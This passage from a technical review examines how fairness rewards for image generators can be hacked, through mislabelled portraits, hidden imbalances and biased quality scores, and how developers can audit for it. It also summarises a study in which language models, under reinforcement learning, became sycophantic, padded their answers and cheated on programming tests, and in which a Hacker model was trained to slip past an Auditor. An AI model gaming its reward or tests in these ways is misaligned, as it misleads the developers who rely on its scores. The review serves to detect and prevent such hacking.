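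In a larger test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liang and colleagues combined GenEval, HPS and CLIP as rewards. The GenEval score rose from 0.20 to 0.92, almost as high as the 0.98 reached by training on GenEval alone. HPS rose from 0.175 to 0.313, compared with 0.364 when it was the only reward. Adding rewards evidently reduces the gain on each one, even when it improves the pictures overall.

The second reward helped with backgrounds because HPS responds to them. Hong and colleagues tried a similar pair, HPS and an object detector, on Janus-Pro, another image generator. The pair gave steadier improvements than either reward alone, but colours remained over-saturated and the pictures still contained distorted objects and duplicated limbs, which neither reward reliably penalises.

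For a fairness reward, the corresponding failure is a realistic portrait with the wrong gender label. HPS, CLIP and an object detector might all score it well, and none of them checks whether the label is right. Adding more rewards like these would not prevent this form of hacking.

### A reward for images without visible defects

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, which penalises the defects directly. They took about 200 generated images, some clean and some defective, and asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether each one contained unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure then refined the question by generating new versions based on examples the model had got wrong and keeping those that best separated clean from defective images. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to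 ignore deliberate artistic styles.

If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, the reward is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

ArtifactReward gave the clean image a higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues had used to test existing rewards. The best of those rewards, ImageReward, did so in 133.

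Adding it to training made the pictures more realistic, according to GPT-4o, the judge in the WISE benchmark. The table shows the results for the larger version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.647 | 0.588 |

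Training on HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic than the original model's. With ArtifactReward, the pictures became much more realistic than the original model's but lost some of the gain in attractiveness. Hong and colleagues attribute that loss to less exaggerated colour.

They did not test fairness or combine the detector with an attribute classifier. The detector would probably catch some of the faces that Shen and colleagues found after training the U-Net, because those had visibly poor skin texture. It would not catch a sharp, natural-looking portrait of a man that the classifier labels female, because the question is about defects and the correct answer is "no".

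Adding the detector could make hacking harder to notice. If some mislabelled portraits have strange skin and others look normal, the combined reward favours the normal-looking ones. Training might then remove the visible flaws without reducing the number of wrong labels. The detector could also be biased, for example by mistaking unusual faces or the way light falls on dark skin for artefacts. Both risks are hypothetical, since nobody has tested for them.

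### Gradients from a smoother reward

Kim and Sim designed their remedy for images that sit on narrow peaks of the reward, as adversarial examples do. They replace each image's score with the lowest score among its close neighbours:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x r(x) \rVert}\right)$$

The radius $\rho$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The expression on the right avoids searching all of it by taking one small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest. This step lowers the score only slightly for an image on a broad plateau, but a lot for one on a narrow peak.

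In each round, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning makes both the image and the generator's weights slightly worse, calculates the gradient with those changes in place, and applies it to the original weights. The reward model doesn't need retraining.

Kim and Sim added this to several methods that backpropagate through HPS. The table gives results for two of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training did not use PickScore or ImageReward.

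| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT with flattened reward | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

With AlignProp alone, HPS rose while PickScore fell below its original value, which looks like mild reward hacking. With the flattened reward, all three scores rose. HPS also rose much more than with AlignProp alone, so part of the benefit may come from generally more effective training. Kim and Sim ran a comparison with 17 human evaluators, which they describe as too small for definitive conclusions.

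To check fairness, they used FID to measure how far each tuned model's images had moved from the original model's. With the flattened reward, this distance fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for the model tuned with ReFL but rose from 88.8 to 92.9 for the one tuned with DRTune. They conclude that their method does not make bias worse than existing methods do. But this distance doesn't measure fairness, because it doesn't show who appears in the images, and a model that stays close to a skewed original will be skewed too.

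In principle, the method would fit Shen and colleagues' alignment loss, which also uses a classifier's gradient. Training would then favour faces that keep the target label even after the worst small change. This could remove labels that depend on a fragile pattern in the pixels. It would not help if the classifier mislabels a whole kind of face, such as men with long hair, because those images would still be mislabelled after a small change.

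Flattening also gives no protection to the simplified classifier from the discussion of adversarial examples. That classifier only adds up weighted brightness values, so its score is equally steep everywhere. Flattening lowers every image's total by the same amount and leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged. Kim and Sim obtained the best results with a radius of $\rho = 0.01$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\rho$ is a Euclidean distance, changing every value in a 512 by 512 image by 1/255 moves the image by about 3.5. The method would therefore examine a much smaller neighbourhood than the range of changes a viewer would fail to notice.

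### Comparing whole sets with real images

*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a reward that scores single images with one that scores a whole set. The experiments used SiT, an image generator trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Training SiT on ImageReward, which scores single images, worsened its FID, which is measured over a whole set, from 8.30 to 34.26. The pictures also lost variety and acquired rainbow patterns. Using FID as the reward instead improved it to 5.77.

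FID normally needs about 50,000 images, which is too many to generate for every update. Li and colleagues therefore keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them at random with new ones from the same categories, and calculate the FID of the updated set. The 50 new images share the resulting reward. They train without a KL penalty, use only the best-scoring quarter of the new images, and regenerate the full set every ten steps.

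An improvement in FID after training on FID could be reward hacking. Li and colleagues checked this with features from DINOv2, an image model that was not used in the reward, and the corresponding distance fell from 230 to 165. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a generator covers, fell slightly from 0.753 to 0.726, but coverage, a related measure, rose from 0.870 to 0.895.

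A newer method, FIDgrad, addresses the problem of shared credit. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) describes it as scoring each image by its own effect on the FID of the current output. An image can therefore earn a high reward while similar images are rare and a lower one once they become common.

Neither method has a fairness target. Their target is the real images, including whatever imbalance those contain. FID describes each set by the average $\mu$ of its features and by their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together:

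$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_g \Sigma_r}\,\right]$$

The subscripts stand for generated and real images. With a single feature, the formula is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, the feature could be 0 for a man, 1 for a woman and 0.5 for an androgynous face. The table compares three sets of doctors with two possible reference sets, one split evenly between men and women and one with 73% men, the share among American ophthalmologists.

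| Generated portraits | Distance from even reference | Distance from reference with 73% men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 men and 10 women | 0 | 0.056 |
| 14 men and 6 women | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| 20 androgynous faces | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the second reference set, the reward would move a balanced generator back towards generating more men. Li and colleagues write that covering the full range of the data is crucial for fair representation. That is true if the generator drops rare groups, but covering the full range doesn't help if the data themselves are skewed.

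With a balanced reference set, however, this kind of reward has two advantages over counting labels. It penalises the androgynous set heavily, whereas a binary classifier might label ten of those faces female and ten male. It also responds to links between attributes. If the reference set has equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and age, the same formula, with one feature for each attribute, gives 0.29 for a set of ten young women and ten old men. Fair-GRPO gives that set a perfect score because it counts gender and age separately.

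FID still cannot detect some patterns. With three binary attributes, a generator can omit four of the eight combinations and still match every average and covariance. Real features also don't isolate gender or age this neatly and mostly describe other things. In a set of 5,000, changing the 50 new portraits from 30% to 50% women raises the overall share by only 0.2 percentage points. MultiMaxPO gives a stronger signal for combinations that developers list in advance.

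No one has tested a distribution-wise reward with a balanced set of portraits, so its demographic benefits remain hypothetical. Li and colleagues tested only ImageNet categories, and they note that free-text prompts would require a different way of building the reference set.

### Fairness constraints inside the reward model

The methods so far take the reward model as given. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, instead change how a reward model for text learns from human choices. The usual model gives a score $r$ to each reply and predicts the probability that people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$:

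$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\, y_w) - r(x,\, y_l)\right)}}$$

Their method, FARO, sorts the pairs by a sensitive attribute and adds a constraint. In the version that they call demographic parity, the average probability given to the reply that people actually preferred must be nearly the same for every group. If $q_i$ is this average for group $i$, training has to keep

$$|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i$$

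for every other group, where $\gamma_i$ is the permitted difference. Training raises the penalty on any constraint that the model violates. Comparing each group with the first one keeps the number of constraints manageable, since nine groups need 8 comparisons instead of 36. A second version makes the comparison separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and a third makes it among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in a school setting.

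Choi and colleagues also give a theorem about what happens when developers tune a language model on the result. If $\Delta$ is the largest disparity between groups in the tuned model's behaviour,

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{plain}}) + \varepsilon$$

The fair and plain models start from the same reference model and use the same KL penalty. They differ only in whether their reward model had the constraint. The slack $\varepsilon$ shrinks with longer and more exact training of the reward model. The bound on the reward model's own disparity has a further error term that depends on the size of the smallest group.

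The proof assumes that tuning reaches the exact optimum under the KL penalty. The bound on $\varepsilon$ also relies on convexity, which neural networks generally lack. The most important step is that a smaller disparity in the reward always leads to a smaller disparity in the tuned model, which can fail if the reference model is already skewed. For example, if the reference model draws men 70% of the time and $\beta = 1$, a reward that scores men and women equally leaves the share of men at 70%, while one that scores women 0.85 higher produces an even split. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption to rule out such cases.

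Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human preferences grouped by sociodemographic attributes, and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Some questions don't contain enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". On these ambiguous questions, the bias score for Gemma 2, a small language model, fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with the demographic parity constraint, while accuracy hardly changed (from 63.9% to 63.2%). The best versions lowered the score from 11.9 to 9.0 for Phi-3 and from 11.4 to 8.0 for Qwen 2.5.

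These are improvements on a fairness benchmark, but they don't test the theorem. The main results come from using the reward model to choose among possible answers, not from retraining language models on it. They are also compared with the original language models rather than with a reward model trained on the same choices without the constraint, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed. Choi and colleagues do make that comparison on a simpler task with census data on employment. There the disparity fell from 0.037 to 0.007 without a loss of accuracy, although the first figure has an uncertainty of 0.026.

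FARO's constraint could miss the biased image scores described earlier. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 to the score of every image of a man, and each training pair shows two men or two women. The extra 0.6 cancels out when the two scores are subtracted, so every probability stays the same and the reward model satisfies the constraint. A generator trained on that reward would still drift towards men. To prevent this, developers would need matched pairs that show different groups, and a constraint that sets the average score gap between the groups to zero.

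### Which failures each change could catch

The table compares how the five approaches handle three problems: a classifier that mislabels portraits, a total that hides an imbalance, and a quality score that favours one group. Except for the skin-tone result for joint training, the entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Change to the reward | Mislabelled portraits | Hidden imbalance | Biased quality score | Fairness test |
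|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rewards (Zhang and colleagues) | Only if another reward checks the same attribute | Only if a reward covers the hidden groups | Largely, for attributes with a fairness reward | Skin tone |
| Defect detector (Hong and colleagues) | Only if the face looks flawed | No | No, and it may add a bias | None |
| Flattened reward (Kim and Sim) | Labels that a slight change would reverse | No | No | Only distance from the original model |
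| Comparison with real images (Li and colleagues) | Possibly, since it uses no gender labels | Links between pairs of attributes, with a balanced reference set | Possibly, as an added reward with a balanced reference set | None |
| Constrained reward model (Choi and colleagues) | No | No | Unequal accuracy, but not a constant bonus for one group | Text only |

For mislabelled portraits, the most direct option is to add to the reward a second attribute classifier with different training data and a different design. In Onoda and colleagues' experiment, two outside classifiers did not show the last rise in the training classifier's score, so including them in the reward would have reduced the incentive for that rise. But developers could then no longer use them as an independent check, because training would raise their scores too.

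## How rewards are audited

Auditing a reward means testing whether it still measures what the developers want. They can do this before, during or after training. A test before training can find a biased reward or an unreliable classifier, but only the trained generator's images can show whether optimisation has exploited that weakness.

### Before training

Fairness training may use both a quality reward and an attribute classifier, which need opposite tests. A quality reward should give the same score when only the person's gender or race changes. A gender classifier should give the same label when gender stays the same but other features change, such as hair, lighting or skin texture.

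To test a quality reward, developers score pairs of matched images against a neutral prompt and average the differences within pairs. Abdel Magid and colleagues found gaps by race and gender this way. The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap that matters. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, about 22 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6, while a gap of 0.1 takes about 785. Small gaps can be worth detecting. In the video study by Cai and colleagues, HPSv2.1 had a gender gap of only 0.10, but training on it greatly reduced the share of men.

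*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* looks inside the reward model instead. It shows that rewards based on CLIP encode perceived demographics in their image features, the list of numbers $h$ that the model computes from a picture. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier trained on those features, finds the direction $v$ that separates, say, men from women. The method then removes that direction before it calculates the reward. If $v$ has length 1, this means replacing $h$ with

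$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

A successful probe is weaker evidence of bias than a gap in scores, because a model can encode gender without using it to score images. CLIP's score is roughly $t \cdot h$, where $t$ represents the prompt and $h$ the image, so a shift of size $d$ along $v$ changes the score by about $d\,(t \cdot v)$, which depends on the prompt. A reward could be neutral for "a person" and biased for "an engineer", so developers should test it with the kinds of prompts they plan to train on.

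The attribute classifier needs to be tested on generated images, with separate error rates for each group. Chen and colleagues sensibly chose their 518 test images so that each gender, age group and race was about equally common. But two genders, three age groups and five races make thirty combinations, or about 17 images each if the images are evenly spread. A classifier that was wrong 16% of the time on one combination would still have a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 2% requires classifying 149 images with no mistakes, or about 4,500 for all thirty combinations.

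### During training

Developers can save the generator at intervals and plot the reward alongside a measure that training doesn't use. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes such plots for a language model on three tasks. Where the model could gain reward by writing longer answers, true performance peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising. Where it could gain reward by agreeing with the user, the two measures rose together for a long time before they separated, so an early check that finds no problem is not enough. In a programming task, the reward rose sharply once the model had found a way to exploit the tests, and true performance fell below its starting level.

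Hacking may be harder to see in such a plot when the reward measures fairness. In Onoda and colleagues' experiment, the outside scores levelled off instead of falling. A developer waiting for them to fall would not have stopped, so the gap between the two curves is a better warning sign than the outside curve alone.

Choosing which saved version to keep is also a mild form of optimisation. Shen and colleagues saved their gender model every 200 iterations over 10,000 iterations and reported the best version. If fifty versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, the best score would be about 2.2 standard errors above the true value. They used ten occupations for validation, separate from the fifty in the final test, which guards against picking a version that happens to suit the test prompts. This separation doesn't protect against mislabelled faces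 if the same classifier both picks the version and measures the result.

### Fair-GRPO's check for reward hacking

Chen and colleagues plotted the training reward and the MGBI, their combined fairness index, as they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Fair-GRPO. They calculated the MGBI for saved versions of the generator on a separate set of prompts. Both measures rose steadily, and the MGBI reached about 0.67. Chen and colleagues describe the MGBI as an external metric and conclude that they avoided reward hacking and "genuinely guided the model to optimize the fairness".

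The prompts were separate, but SpaFreq supplied the labels for both curves. The table uses the twenty doctors to show why this matters. The average reward is the Fair-GRPO reward for gender before standardisation.

| Portraits | Labels (male, female) | Viewers see (men, women) | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14, 6 | 14, 6 | −0.34 | 0.88 |
| Women replace four of the men | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0 | 1 |
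| Four men get the label "female" | 10, 10 | 14, 6 | 0 | 1 |

The reward and the entropy both depend on the classifier's labels, so both rise by the same amounts whether the generator depicts more women or misleads the classifier.

The check does rule out some other failures. The MGBI covers 6,000 images from neutral prompts and 1,000 for each of the nine loaded descriptions, so the improvement was not an accident of the small training groups. The result is also good evidence that the improvement carries over to prompts worded differently from those used in training, at least as measured by SpaFreq.

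SpaFreq was highly accurate on its 518 test images, but none of them came from the trained generator, so the test does not show how accurate it is on that generator's images. The paper and its appendices describe no human review of those images. Readers can inspect the paper's sample pictures from before and after training, but there are too few to give an error rate.

A stronger check would have taken little extra work, because Chen and colleagues had already run two outside classifiers on the 518 images. One of them, FairFace's, made about 41 gender errors and SpaFreq made 11, so these two must have disagreed on 30 to 52 images (6% to 10%). Running both on the trained generator's images would have shown whether disagreement had grown, and in particular whether FairFace's classifier gave a male label to more of the portraits that SpaFreq labelled female.

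The team used a careful procedure to label the classifier's training images. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, each labelled the attributes of the person shown. An image passed if all three models gave the same answer, or if two did with an average confidence above 0.6. Two people independently reviewed the remaining images, and a third settled any disagreement. An audit using this procedure would also need people to check a random sample of the images on which the models agreed, since all three might mislabel a misleading portrait.

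Of the reported results that don't depend on SpaFreq, only FID might reflect who is depicted, because the team compared the images with a photo set it had built to be demographically balanced. But FID hardly tracks the fairness index, MGBI. Two rival methods raised MGBI by almost the same amount, to 0.577 and 0.579, while FID improved from 143.3 to 137.3 for one and worsened to 155.6 for the other. The better FID under Fair-GRPO therefore adds little support for its fairness gain.

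Images without a label could also distort the index. When Chen and colleagues calculate the MGBI, the classifier can leave an image unlabelled if its confidence is too low, and they filter out partly hidden faces. If eight of the fourteen men became too ambiguous to label, the remaining count would be six men and six women, a perfect score, although no more women had appeared. This is only a possibility in principle, but Chen and colleagues do not report the share of unlabelled images before and after training, which would be easy to include.

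None of this suggests that Fair-GRPO did hack its reward. The published check simply can't tell whether it did.

### Classifiers that training has not used

The usual safeguard after training is to measure the result with a different classifier from the one used in training, as Shen and colleagues did. They also used different versions of CLIP and DINO to measure how much the images had changed, although these were larger models from the same families as those in the training loss.

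A separate classifier can catch errors that only the first one makes. It will miss errors they share, which may well occur if both learned from the same photographs or rely on the same cues, such as hair length. For example, FairFace's classifier is not fully independent of SpaFreq, because SpaFreq's training images include the FairFace collection. In the U-Net experiment by Shen and colleagues, the separate classifier did not reveal the mislabelled faces.

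Beigi and colleagues report similar evidence from text. One method they tested looks for exploits by finding replies on which several reward models disagree. With this method, a language model still gave in to users' wrong objections 47.6% of the time, compared with 34.1% before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to shared biases that the reward models learned from the same data.

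Developers can measure how independent a second classifier is if people have labelled some of the images. They take the portraits that the training classifier got wrong and count how many the second one also got wrong. If FairFace's classifier made its errors independently of SpaFreq's, it would mislabel about 8% of those portraits. If it mislabelled 60%, its agreement with SpaFreq would be weak evidence that a label was correct.

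Another test uses prompts that state the person's gender. Shen and colleagues asked a generator trained on occupations for a painting of a woman, and it still produced women, so training had not made it ignore this request. A similar test could help to detect hacking. If developers ask the trained generator for male doctors and the classifier labels many of the pictures female, either the generator no longer follows the prompt or the classifier is wrong, and developers can tell which by looking at the pictures.

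### Human raters

Zhang and colleagues hired raters to judge skin-tone diversity directly. The raters saw two sets of six images for the same prompt, made by different generators from the same random seeds, and chose the more diverse set. According to the written guidelines, "a portrait of a police officer" should not produce only light or only dark skin. The guidelines included examples in which a balanced set was better than a mostly light one. For image quality, raters compared single images, with 400 prompts and five raters for each comparison.

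Judging whole sets suits a fairness goal and avoids the classifier, but six images is a small set, so chance affects the comparison. On the assumptions used earlier, the most common skin tone made up about 73% of the original generator's portraits of occupations and 64% after training. If the sets were independent, the trained generator's set would contain more people with other skin tones than the original's in 51% of comparisons, the same number in 23% and fewer in 26%. With ties split at random, the trained generator would win about 63% of the time. A test with a hundred prompts would usually detect this advantage. Using the same seeds probably reduces the chance variation somewhat.

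Such a test shows which generator is more diverse, but not how close either is to the target. A generator could win most comparisons even if two-thirds of its portraits had the same skin tone. The test also doesn't label individual portraits, so developers can't use it to check whether the classifier has become less accurate.

To estimate how often the classifier mislabels faces, raters have to label portraits one at a time. They should not see the classifier's label or know which generator made the portrait, and they need a "cannot tell" option. The review by Shen and colleagues showed that mislabelled faces existed, but not how common they were. Measuring a change in the error rate takes more work. If the rate among portraits labelled female rises from 2% to 5%, an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires nearly 600 such portraits from each generator.

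### Correcting for classifier errors

If developers know how often a classifier is wrong, they can correct its counts by rearranging the earlier formula for the measured share of women. With $m_w$ for the measured share, $p_w$ for the true share, and $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_m$ for the proportions of women and men that the classifier labels correctly, the result is

$$p_w = \frac{m_w - (1 - \alpha_m)}{\alpha_w + \alpha_m - 1}$$

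If a classifier recognises 98% of women but only 90% of men, and it labels half of the portraits female, the corrected share of women is $(0.50 - 0.10)/0.88$, or about 45%. With more than two groups, the correction becomes a set of linear equations, with one error rate for each way of confusing two groups.

Teo and colleagues developed a fuller version of this idea called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), which uses a statistical model of the classifier's mistakes. It reduced the error in measuring the gender balance of StyleGAN2, one of the face generators they studied, from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true value. If the true share were 50%, the error would fall from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.3. They report that CLEAM takes little extra computation.

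The correction fails if optimisation has changed the error rates. Take the twenty doctors again, with ten labels of each kind after training but four men among the portraits labelled female. A developer who assumes that the classifier still recognises 97.9% of both groups, as SpaFreq did on its test images, calculates

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.021}{0.958} = 0.50$$

and concludes that the split is even. In fact the classifier now recognises only ten of the fourteen men, or 71.4%, and all six women. With those figures the formula gives

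$$\frac{0.50 - 0.286}{0.714} = 0.30$$

which is the true share. The formula works in both cases, but the first calculation uses error rates from before training. A correction with outdated rates may be worse than none, because it makes a wrong number look as if someone had checked it.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the trained generator's output. Suppose the classifier labels half of 10,000 portraits female, and people check a random 400 of the 10,000. If the classifier labels 200 of those 400 female but people label only 120 female, the classifier overstates the share of women by 20 percentage points, and the corrected figure is 30%. The margin of error is about 4 points, hardly better than the 4.5 from using the human labels alone. But if the classifier is wrong on only 2% of portraits, the margin is less than 2 points, compared with about 5 for human labels alone.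 The human sample therefore also shows whether the classifier is still accurate enough to save labelling effort.

### Training a model to detect exploitation

The checks described so far are separate from the reward. Adversarial Reward Auditing, a two-stage method for language models by Beigi and colleagues, instead uses a detector that lowers the reward during training whenever it flags suspected exploitation.

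In the first stage, a language model, the Hacker, learns to write replies that score highly on a fixed reward model. A small network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a reply is genuine. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor accepts its replies as genuine, so it learns exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet detect. The Auditor then trains on those exploits.

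The Auditor needs examples of exploitation, but a high-scoring reply from the Hacker may simply be good. To separate the two, the method uses pairs of replies that people have already compared. In the reward model's activations, the step from the rejected reply to the preferred one gives a direction of improvement. The method calculates

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

for each of the Hacker's replies. Here $G$ measures how far its reward exceeds that of the preferred reply, and $C$ measures how well the step from the rejected reply to the Hacker's reply lines up with the direction of improvement. A reply with a high $S$ has earned extra reward in a way that doesn't resemble what people preferred, and the Auditor learns to treat it as an exploit.

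In the second stage, developers train a fresh copy of the language model on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, usually 2 or 3, sets how severely doubt reduces the reward.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needlessly long answers, and programs that cheat on their tests. The table shows part of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. All figures except length and helpfulness are percentages.

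| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Cheats on tests | Passes held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| With a stronger KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
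| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The Auditor removed most of the exploitation while keeping nearly all the gain in helpfulness, but cheating on tests was still far more common than before reinforcement learning. Both the Auditor and the retrained reward model use the Hacker's replies, so comparing them suggests that judging each reply during training adds a benefit beyond that of the better data.

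The Auditor also distinguished genuine replies from exploits that the reward model could not tell apart. On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative replies, all with high rewards, the average reward was 0.91 for the genuine replies and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 for the genuine replies and 0.21 for the exploits.

How well the Auditor detects exploits in general is less clear. In one set of results, its error rates of between 4% and 9% imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on every task. The AUC is the chance that it ranks a random genuine reply above a random exploit. Another test in the same paper reports an average AUC of 0.82, so it presumably used harder replies. An Auditor trained on one task can also fail on another: one trained on long answers reached an AUC of only 0.55 on programs that cheat, where chance would give 0.5.

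The tasks did not include fairness or image generation. A similar Auditor might work for an attribute classifier, since portraits it mislabels may produce unusual internal activations. But the poor transfer to cheating programs suggests that this Auditor would need its own examples of mislabelled portraits, which people would have to identify.

The gating formula would also need to change, because fairness rewards can be negative. Suppose the generator produces ten women and ten men, but the classifier labels four of the men female. Under Fair-GRPO, each of the fourteen portraits labelled female gets −0.85. If the Auditor scored the women 0.89 and the mislabelled men 0.21, gating with $\gamma = 2$ would change the women's reward to −0.67 and the mislabelled men's to −0.04. Training would then favour the mislabelled men over the women. Leaving suspect portraits out of the count and giving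 them a fixed low reward would avoid this.

An Auditor of this kind would not catch every biased quality score either. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that align with people's preferences or come from flaws in the preference data. If the people who compared the images preferred pictures of White doctors, the Auditor would classify a reward for depicting more White doctors as genuine.

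### A possible audit protocol

The following protocol combines the methods above. No published study has tested them all together, and the sample sizes come from the calculations in this section.

1. Before training, write down the target distribution for each kind of prompt, including combinations of attributes, and how many ambiguous faces would be acceptable. Set aside one outside classifier that will play no part in the reward or in choosing which version to keep.
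2. Score about 800 matched pairs with each quality reward, using the kinds of prompts planned for training. Report the gap for each kind of prompt as well as the average.
3. Have people label about 600 portraits that the training classifier calls female and 600 that it calls male, all from the original generator. Calculate the error rates of both classifiers and how often they make the same mistake. For race or age, do the same for each group.
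4. At regular intervals during training, generate images from a fixed set of prompts that training does not use. Record the score from each classifier, how often the two disagree and how many images have no label. Pause and look at the images if the training classifier's score keeps rising while the other levels off, or if disagreements or unlabelled images become more common.
5. After training, repeat the human labelling on new portraits from the trained generator, mixed with some from the original so that raters cannot tell which is which. Correct the measured shares with the new error rates, and report them separately for each kind of prompt and for combinations of attributes .
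6. Compare the error rates from before and after. If they have grown in the direction that improves the fairness score, treat the difference as probable hacking and report the shares that people see. If they have not changed but some prompts remain unbalanced, look first for poor transfer.

For gender, this comes to about 2,400 portraits, or 7,200 judgements with three raters per portrait. That is a substantial cost for a small team, but Teo and colleagues paid for labels on about 18,000 images in their study of measurement error.
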